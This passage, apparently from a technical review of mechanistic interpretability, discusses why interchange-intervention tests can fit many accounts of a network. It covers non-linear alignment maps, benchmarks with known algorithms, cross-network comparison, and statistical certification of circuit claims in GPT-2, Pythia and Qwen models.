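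- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer holds enough information to identify the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

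In the earlier example of a network that adds three digits, a middle layer carries a + b on one account and b + c on the other. The map gives each input a unique code and writes that code into every coordinate. The input (1, 2, 3) might become (0.123, 0.123), and (4, 5, 7) might become (0.457, 0.457). We assign the first coordinate to the account's variable and leave the second unassigned.

Swapping the first coordinate from (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives (0.457, 0.123). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. Under the a + b account, the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that make the network output 12. Under the b + c account, we choose ones that make it output 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives either account an IIA of 100% on the same network.

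This construction uses every assumption. The codes work because different inputs have different activations. Activations that give the answer 12 exist because the network can produce every answer from that layer. The map never runs out of unused activations because there are only countably many combinations to place, and uncountably many activation vectors give each answer. The network has to solve the task already because a reversible map changes nothing when there is no swap, so it can't correct a wrong answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to pass on the information that later variables need.

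The assumptions are idealised but plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Language models may be unable to output a few of their tokens, but this seems to be rare.

The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table that contains the algorithm's predictions and the activations needed to produce them. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists. It does not show that gradient descent can find one from a limited number of examples, or that a map found this way would work on new examples.

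### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They used a reversible residual network as the non-linear map, and could make it more powerful by adding layers or making it wider.

The first task was hierarchical equality, in which the network checks whether two pairs of items are both matching or both non-matching. With linear maps, IIA for the usual algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original DAS work, which could suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a randomly initialised network.

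One algorithm stored the first item unchanged, and its IIA stayed near 50% for every kind of map. When the non-linear map was trained on 1,000 examples, its IIA on those examples exceeded 99%. When it was trained on 1.28 million, its IIA did not exceed 55% even on the training set. The map could memorise the small training set but not the large one, as one would expect if the proof's construction requires enormous capacity.

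The main test used indirect object identification (IOI) and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a non-linear map at the middle layer, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

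This goes beyond the theorem, which requires a network that solves the task. It probably happens because the test pairs involve swaps, and each swap lets the map supply the right name. Without a swap, the untrained model would still fail. Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy would therefore reveal the problem here, but not in a trained model that does the task well using some other algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA from the start, and one with four layers did almost as well except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. As the model learned the task, simpler maps became enough to find the variable.

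That pattern suggests training makes the name order easier to read from the activations, which would be reasonable evidence that the model has learned something relevant. But researchers can't determine from it how complex a map to allow. With a simple map, they may miss a variable that the model encodes in a complicated way, and a complex map may compute the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to have a principled solution.

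### Restricting the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS normally does. This rules out the lookup table in the proof, and in the IOI experiment it gave scores that roughly followed the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. Many concepts seem to be stored that way, though researchers have reported exceptions in recurrent networks and in how language models represent syntax. Some alleged exceptions are less of a problem. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a circle fits inside a two-dimensional linear subspace, which DAS can swap.

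But linearity doesn't guarantee a unique account. The tiny networks had many perfect mappings even though the researchers only sorted activations into 0 and 1. In the Pythia experiments, a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can perform part of the task itself. A linear map can also use a dormant direction.

Testing on new inputs rules out maps that have memorised their training pairs. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in the two sets. For the randomly initialised model, they no longer found a working alignment, even with a complex map. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still had an IIA of 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

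This is probably the best evidence against a sceptical reading of the theorem. The paper's main text mentions only that the map fails to generalise to unseen names, but the appendix shows this failure for the untrained model and not the trained one. A stricter split therefore distinguished a model that had learned IOI from one that hadn't. Choosing that split requires the researcher to know what kind of novelty matters. If they had kept only the sentences separate, as in the main experiment, the untrained model would have passed. New inputs also can't separate accounts that agree on all inputs. XOR has only four input pairs, and the multiple accounts of the tiny networks had already passed on all of them.

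Comparing the score with that of an untrained network serves the same purpose as the random-weights check on a subspace. If only the trained model does well, it has learned something that the map can use, though not necessarily the proposed algorithm. The comparison assumes that the map can extract information equally easily from both networks, which was not always true. For the two smallest Pythia models, IIA was lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training had concentrated these models' activations in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract. A score below the untrained baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable.

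Another option is to penalise complex maps. The same problem arose with probes, because a powerful probe may learn a task by itself. Researchers proposed several remedies:

- Train the probe on arbitrary labels as well, to see how much it can memorise.
- Report accuracy at each level of complexity instead of a single number.
- Measure how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help.

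All of these could be adapted to alignment maps, and the first already has been. They would expose maps that succeed mostly because of their own capacity. But using them requires assuming that networks encode variables simply, and deciding how to measure simplicity and how to weigh it against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled these questions.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also reports that neither sparsity nor simplicity singled out one explanation in the tiny networks, and asks whether it would be reasonable to reject a completely different account because it has one extra node. Preferring simpler accounts seems a sensible way to choose what to test next. But an account's simplicity is weak evidence that the network works that way, because there is no general reason to expect gradient descent to find the simplest circuit.

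### Testing metrics on systems with known accounts

Researchers could instead look for a stricter test than IIA. To find out which tests work, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten systems, each with a known correct high-level description, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. The benchmark includes a simulated gas described by the gas laws, a predator-prey simulation, a gene network, a transformer compiled from a known program, and a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote the alignment map by hand and made incorrect versions by altering the system, the description or the map.

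The tests covered more than thirty metrics, including output error, probes and measures of similarity between representations. A good metric should give a normalised error of at most 0.10 to a correct account and at least 0.15 to an incorrect one. The metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall. Many of the others either couldn't be applied to most systems or gave high errors to correct accounts.

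In six further experiments, the researchers created errors that were invisible in ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. They ran each metric 100 times on the correct and incorrect versions and checked for a statistically significant difference. IIA detected two of the six errors, while the researchers' own metric, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six.

For each intervention, CAE measures

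error = D(the algorithm's variables, the network's variables translated by the alignment map)

where D is a measure of difference and both sets of values come from after the intervention. CAE is the average over many interventions. It differs from IIA in several ways. It can compare intermediate variables as well as the output, it often changes several variables at once, and it also disturbs parts of the system that the account says are irrelevant.

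Disturbing the parts that an account leaves out can expose errors that swapping alone misses. Suppose an account says that a network copies its input x to the output, but the network really computes x XOR z, where z is an omitted unit that happens to be 0 in every test run. Swapping x always has the predicted effect, so IIA is 100%. Setting z to 1 reverses the output and reveals the omission. When Méloux and colleagues ran the test without disturbing the omitted parts, CAE missed two of the six errors.

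One could object, as with dormant directions, that z makes no difference if it is 0 on every real input. Disturbing unmapped parts can also penalise correct accounts. In one of the six experiments, it raised the error of the correct version, which made the incorrect version harder to distinguish. A high CAE therefore shows that an account doesn't hold under the interventions tried, but the account may not have been meant to hold under them.

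For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an incorrect account nearly every time, but rare errors took more. One false account of transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a list was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the first number is less often the smallest in a longer list. By the same reasoning, if an account is wrong in one case out of 100, it takes about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of exposing it.

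These results are good evidence that IIA misses errors that a broader causal test can catch, but they are less informative about non-uniqueness. CAE scores one algorithm with one map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could still pass. They reduce this risk by requiring each part of the system to belong to at most one variable, which excludes maps that mix the parts freely, but two ordinary accounts could still both have zero error. The researchers also designed the metric and the errors it had to detect, and the benchmark supplies the correct map, which nobody has for a trained language model.

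### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many accounts fit one network, it might be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two accounts are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole families of implementations, so it doesn't matter that one network has several valid descriptions.

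Their method, called congruity, starts by making variants of each network. They alter components outside the circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the account unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other with little error. With n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If s is the number in which the network's own variant is at least as close, then

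congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the own variant always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If it wins half the time, s is n and congruity is 1, because the activations don't distinguish the networks. With ten rounds and 12 wins out of 20, congruity is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They compiled the programs into transformers and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity reflected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

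They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on IOI. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and design choices, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. The toy task is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the algorithm there.

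If the method works, an account of Pythia-160M could carry over to Pythia-2.8B, which would save a lot of effort. But a false account would carry over just as easily, because measuring congruity never involves testing an account against a network. The method also relies on a circuit search to determine which components can be altered, so a mistake about the circuit would affect which networks count as variants.

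The underlying theory also permits more than one account. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar accounts only to the extent that each account restricts its implementations. The account "the model computes the right answer" barely restricts them. Citing Sutter and colleagues, they point out that if every alignment map is allowed, even detailed accounts become this permissive, and calling two of them equivalent is uninformative.

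### Accepting several accounts

Researchers could also decide that they don't need a unique account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* sets out this pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the network, and several can be good at once. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

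The comparison fits some accounts of the tiny networks, since two formulas that differ only in whether 1 or 0 stands for "true" will always predict the same experimental results. It fits less well when the accounts put a variable in different neurons. Suppose two neurons can each act as OR when swapped, and two researchers each name a different one as the only place where the network stores OR. They should disagree about the effect of removing one of the neurons, or of retraining the network with it frozen. The two accounts predict equally well only within the set of swaps that both have passed.

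The pragmatic view therefore works best when researchers say what they want to predict and test the accounts on those predictions. To change a model's answers on IOI sentences, they can use any variable that does so reliably. Which account is right matters more when they want to know how the model will behave on sentences unlike those in the data set, because rival accounts can agree on every familiar sentence and differ on new ones. The study suggests that the dispute over DAS directions disappears once each side states its goals. That seems true of the disagreement about control, but whether the intact model uses a given direction is still a factual question that experiments can help answer.

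A researcher who wants more than control can still make progress without proving that an account is unique. They can name its most plausible rivals, find swaps for which the accounts predict different results, and run those swaps. One swap was enough to separate the two readings of p and q. Two accounts that no possible intervention can separate may differ only in notation. But if some intervention does separate them, a perfect score on a test that omitted it is no reason to prefer either account.

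## What evidence supports a claim about what a head or MLP feature does?

The statement "head 8.10 signals to the name movers which name is repeated" contains four claims about GPT-2 small: the head matters to the task, its output carries a particular variable, it gets that variable from particular inputs, and the name movers use the variable in a particular way. Rival explanations can share some of these claims and differ on others, so each claim needs a test that could refute it.

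| Claim | A test that could refute it | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters | Ablate it, or patch it from another input, and see whether the output changes | What information it carries |
| It carries variable V | Swap its activation between inputs that differ in V, and compare the output with a prediction | Whether it carries something else that changed along with V, and which component computed V |
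| It computes V from stated inputs | Change one of those inputs only where it enters the component, and predict the new V | Whether anything later uses V |
| Later components read V as stated | Change V only on the connection to a named reader, and predict how the reader responds | What other components do with V, and what happens on other kinds of text |

Researchers can easily mistake evidence that a component matters for evidence about what information it carries. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which proposes a five-stage method for analysing features, treats "activation patching" and "interchange interventions" as the same technique, but only an interchange intervention compares the result with a prediction.

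### A head in the IOI circuit

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran interchange interventions on every head and every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, including head 8.10, one of the model's four S-inhibition heads. They used two prompts, a source and a base, that differed only in which name was repeated and so had different right answers. They copied a head's output at the last word of the source prompt into the model's run on the base prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the source's answer.

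Swapping any single head succeeded on at most 7.3% of 2,048 prompt pairs, and swapping any two succeeded on at most 46.6%. Swapping heads 8.10, 8.6 and 7.9 together succeeded on 90.5%. Adding head 8.10 to the other two therefore raises the success rate by at least 43.9 percentage points, although someone who swapped it alone might have concluded that it hardly matters.

The 90.5% is weaker evidence about what the three heads carry. Repeating "Mary" instead of "John" changes both which name is repeated and where that name first occurred, so the result fits either label, "identity of the repeated name" or "position of the repeated name". Using altered sentences, Wang and colleagues showed that position has the larger effect for the S-inhibition heads as a group. It is less certain what head 8.10 itself carries, because Mueller and colleagues' best assignment gave identity to one of the four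 heads.

According to the published account, head 8.10 only copies a signal that duplicate-token and induction heads have written at the second "John". One could test this by copying those earlier heads' outputs from a prompt with the positions inverted into head 8.10's value input only. If the account is right, head 8.10 should write the opposite position. If its output doesn't change, it gets the signal from somewhere else. Copying the same outputs only into its key input would test whether they also determine where it attends.

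Weight inspection is a useful second check. Multiplying a duplicate-token head's output matrix by head 8.10's value and output matrices shows whether head 8.10 can pass on what the earlier head writes. A product near zero would count against a direct connection, though the signal might still travel through an MLP layer in between. A large product shows only that the connection is possible, because the weights alone don't determine how strong the signal is on real text.

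The last claim, about the name movers, can be tested by using path patching to copy head 8.10's output from the position-inverted prompt into only the name movers' queries. If the account is correct, their attention should shift from "Mary" towards "John". Even a clear shift would not show how the same output affects the backup and negative heads.

Testing a claim's predictions on new kinds of sentences can expose gaps that none of these swaps would, as sentences with a repeated "Mary" did for the S-inhibition heads. *From Correlation to Cause* makes such tests a separate stage and changes the type of input in three ways.

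A control on a random network matters most when the experimenter has fitted something, such as a DAS direction within head 8.10's output. The same search should fail when the weights are random. Swapping whole heads involves no fitting, but researchers still select the heads, so they need to know how often randomly chosen heads succeed. In a model with half a billion parameters, random sets of two to nine heads succeeded about 1% of the time, according to He and colleagues.

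### An MLP feature

The same steps apply to an MLP feature, which an invented example shows with simpler numbers. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature h "this word is a name that has occurred before". It reads two directions in the residual stream. One, r, is 1 if the word has occurred before and 0 otherwise. The other, n, is 1 if the word is a name. The feature computes

h = relu(r + n − 1)

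At the second "John", r and n are both 1, so h is 1. At the first "John", r is 0, so h is 0.

If setting h to 0 changes the model's answer, the feature matters. To test what information it carries, researchers could replace its value at the second "John" with its value from a sentence that has a new name there. If the feature detects repeated names, the model should then behave as if no name were repeated. But a feature that computes relu(r), and so responds to any repeated word, would pass the same test, because the tested words are all names. A sentence that contains "dog" twice distinguishes the two features, because h is 0 at the second "dog" while relu(r) is 1.

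A third possibility is that an earlier layer has already computed "repeated name" and written it along a direction q, which the feature copies. The feature is then relu(q), which equals h on every text, including the one about dogs, so ordinary data cannot distinguish the two. The researchers can distinguish them by changing r from 1 to 0 only where it enters the feature. This makes h equal to relu(0 + 1 − 1), or 0, while relu(q) stays at 1.

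The weights should be consistent with that result. The feature's input weights have dot products of 1, 1 and 0 with r, n and q if the feature computes the variable, and 0, 0 and 1 if it copies the variable. Directions in real models overlap, so the dot products are rarely exactly 0 or 1. A feature spread over many neurons has no single set of input weights, so researchers have to rely more on the swaps.

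Suppose a later head gives each word an attention score of 3h and divides its attention between the second "John", where h is 1, and "gave", where h is 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so "John" gets e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. Setting h to 0 at "John" only in the input to this head's keys should reduce that to 50%. If it stays at 95%, this head gets its signal from elsewhere, even if h affects the answer through other components.

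The random control here is to give the MLP layer random weights and search it for a feature that fits the label equally well. Since r and n are already in the layer's input, a large enough random layer may well contain one. If it does, a good fit is poor evidence that training built the feature, as with the DAS direction in MLP layer 8.

### Networks with a known algorithm built in

We usually don't know the right label for what a component does in a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a method for finding or describing circuits works. One solution is to train networks to contain a chosen algorithm. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) produced 86 small transformers this way in *InterpBench*.

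Most of them start from a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights. The result computes the right algorithm but looks unlike a trained network, since most of its weights are zero. The researchers therefore train a second transformer by gradient descent to match the compiled one, using three losses:

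1. On ordinary inputs, the network should give the right answer.
2. When the same swap is made to a component and to the algorithm step assigned to it, the outputs should match.
3. Swapping a component with no assigned step should leave the answer unchanged.

The third loss is their addition to an earlier training method. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is a + b − c, where a is 3x + 2 and both b and c equal x. Swapping a always gives the predicted result, so the network satisfies the first two losses. But b and c also affect the output, though they cancel in ordinary runs. If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 3, swapping b alone changes the output from 5 to 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The third loss penalises this change. In tests, networks trained without this loss often relied on components outside the intended circuit.

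The benchmark ranked circuit-discovery methods more clearly than earlier comparisons had. On its 16 main models, ACDC did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had seemed about equally good before. EAP did poorly, possibly because the gradients it relies on were very small in these networks. The researchers had trained the networks until both kinds of swap succeeded 100% of the time, which may have made the gradients so small.

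There are other reasons to doubt that results on these networks transfer to ordinary language models:

- The networks are tiny and run one algorithm each. The version trained on a simplified IOI circuit has six layers of four heads.
- The third loss discourages backups and cancelling components, which cause much of the difficulty in ordinary models.
- Training makes the intended circuit true according to interchange interventions, so methods that use similar interventions have an advantage. Under zero ablation, components outside the circuit did have effects. Gupta and colleagues allow that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

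They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on these networks won't work on large models. That is a sensible default assumption, but the small gradients suggest that a method could fail here for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

Researchers can also check faithfulness scores against a known circuit, as Geng and colleagues did in ten of these networks. Faithfulness under resample ablation misranked at most 9.3% of the pairs that included the built-in circuit, and the differences were small. Under zero ablation, it misranked 71.7% of such pairs on one task, where the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit in the pair.

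The original benchmark mainly tests whether a method finds the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds functional descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits. It traces each component to the program variable it implements, so a proposed role can be marked right or wrong, which is much closer to testing a claim about what the component does.

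Building an algorithm into a transformer is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to the benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile in time, which left eight. Such benchmarks therefore favour algorithms that are easy to train into a small transformer, and those may also be easier than average to find.

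### Twenty-nine successes in 29 swaps

Researchers test each claim on a sample of inputs. Suppose they plan 29 random swaps in advance and all 29 come out as predicted. If the true success rate were 0.9, the chance of this would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and any lower rate would make it smaller. They can therefore rule out a true rate of 0.9 or less at the 5% level. With 28 swaps they could not, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

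This result doesn't show whether the researchers named the variable correctly. If all 29 swaps changed both the identity and the position of the repeated name, the result supports either label equally well, and more swaps of the same kind wouldn't help. To distinguish the labels, they would need swaps that change the identity or the position but not both.

The calculation also assumes that researchers test only one component. Suppose they test ten, each with a true success rate of exactly 0.9, and report any that succeed 29 times out of 29. The chance that they report at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰, or about 38%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by ten, after which each component needs 51 successes without a failure.

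Researchers also like to check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) allows this by using confidence sequences, which are intervals updated during the experiment that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value. The more efficient version works like a series of bets. The experimenter starts with capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is 0.9. At the maximum stake, a success multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate is 0.9, these bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore check after every swap and reject the hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20.

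The stake starts at zero and rises over the first few swaps, so an unbroken run of successes reaches 20 on the 64th swap. Being free to stop at any time raises the minimum from 29 swaps to 64. Asiaee also reports 64 for a simplified version of an image classifier with an estimated fidelity of 0.99. A cruder method, which ignores how little the results vary, needed 1,141 trials.

The certified fidelity also depends on which interventions the experimenter samples. The fidelity of 0.99 came from swapping each retained unit with probability 0.1. When that probability was 0.5, the same simplified network had a fidelity of only 0.69, and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 0.9.

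Asiaee certified that IOI circuits of 3 and 13 heads in GPT-2 small each recover at least 90% of the logit difference, using 110 and 102 prompts respectively. Asiaee states that the method makes estimates reliable but doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

Statistical tests can also compare a whole circuit with an ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

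- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

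Passing one of Shi and colleagues' tests is weaker evidence than failing one. Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so almost any circuit will pass if the test uses too few inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

The sufficiency test compares a candidate circuit with 100 random circuits. The candidate passes only if the results clearly show that it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits, which requires beating 96 of the 100. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the whole model. This is good evidence that the two circuits contain components that matter, but not good evidence of what those components do.

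### What 220 certificates established

He and colleagues went further and calculated how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. For each claim they define an information distance, D*. It measures how much an average trial helps to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the experimenter accepts an error rate of α and is sure to reach a verdict eventually, the expected number of trials is at least

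log(1/α) / D*

If swaps for a set of heads always succeed and the claimed success rate is above 0.9, D* is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. At the 5% level, the minimum is 3.00 / 0.105, or about 28.4 swaps, which rounds up to the 29 above. If the true rate is 0.905, D* is about 0.00014 and the minimum rises to roughly 21,000 swaps. The number of swaps needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

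If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens, for example, when someone wants to show that a head carries position rather than identity, but every swap changes both.

The researchers then counted how many heads carry the answer to IOI sentences in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, which were trained identically except for their random seeds. All six models were 98.9–99.8% accurate. To make the model prefer the source's answer more than 90% of the time, they had to swap three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. At a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

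Equal accuracy therefore doesn't imply that the same number of heads carry the answer. The exact counts depend on the chosen threshold, however. The three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, so a 91% threshold would have raised the count to four.

Selecting the best set of heads on a small sample also leads to false claims. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, using 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time.

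The largest experiment covered 16 combinations of model and task, drawn from seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: IOI, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot, and registered 14 claims along with how much testing they expected the claims to need. They then tested the claims on newly drawn prompts. Of the 224 claims, they tested 223 and certified 220.

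Each of the 220 certificates establishes, with an error rate of at most 5%, that some set of at most k attention heads passes a swap test with probability above τ. The test replaces the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a source prompt, and the set succeeds if the model then prefers the source's answer to the base prompt's. The thresholds τ ranged from 0.5 to 0.98. The three failures were all at 0.98 in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded about 98.1% of the time and 200,000 swaps weren't enough to confirm that the true rate was above 98%.

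The ratio of 220 to 223 shows that the method can confirm true claims with a predictable number of swaps. For 89% of the certified claims, that number fell within the range predicted in advance. The ratio doesn't measure the share of published circuit claims that would pass testing, because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot had already suggested were true. The claims also overlap, since a set that proves "at most three heads suffice" also proves "at most four heads suffice".

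Separate certificates ruled out smaller sets, which settled the exact number of heads needed for a threshold of 0.9 in 6 of the 16 combinations. For example, recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion, although all three models are almost perfectly accurate.

None of the certificates specifies what the heads compute or how later components use their output. In the multiple-choice prompts, for example, the source prompt moves the right option to another letter, so its position in the list and its letter change together. A certified set of heads might carry the position, the letter, or an answer that is ready for output. Prompts with different option letters, like those Mueller and colleagues used, would help separate these possibilities.
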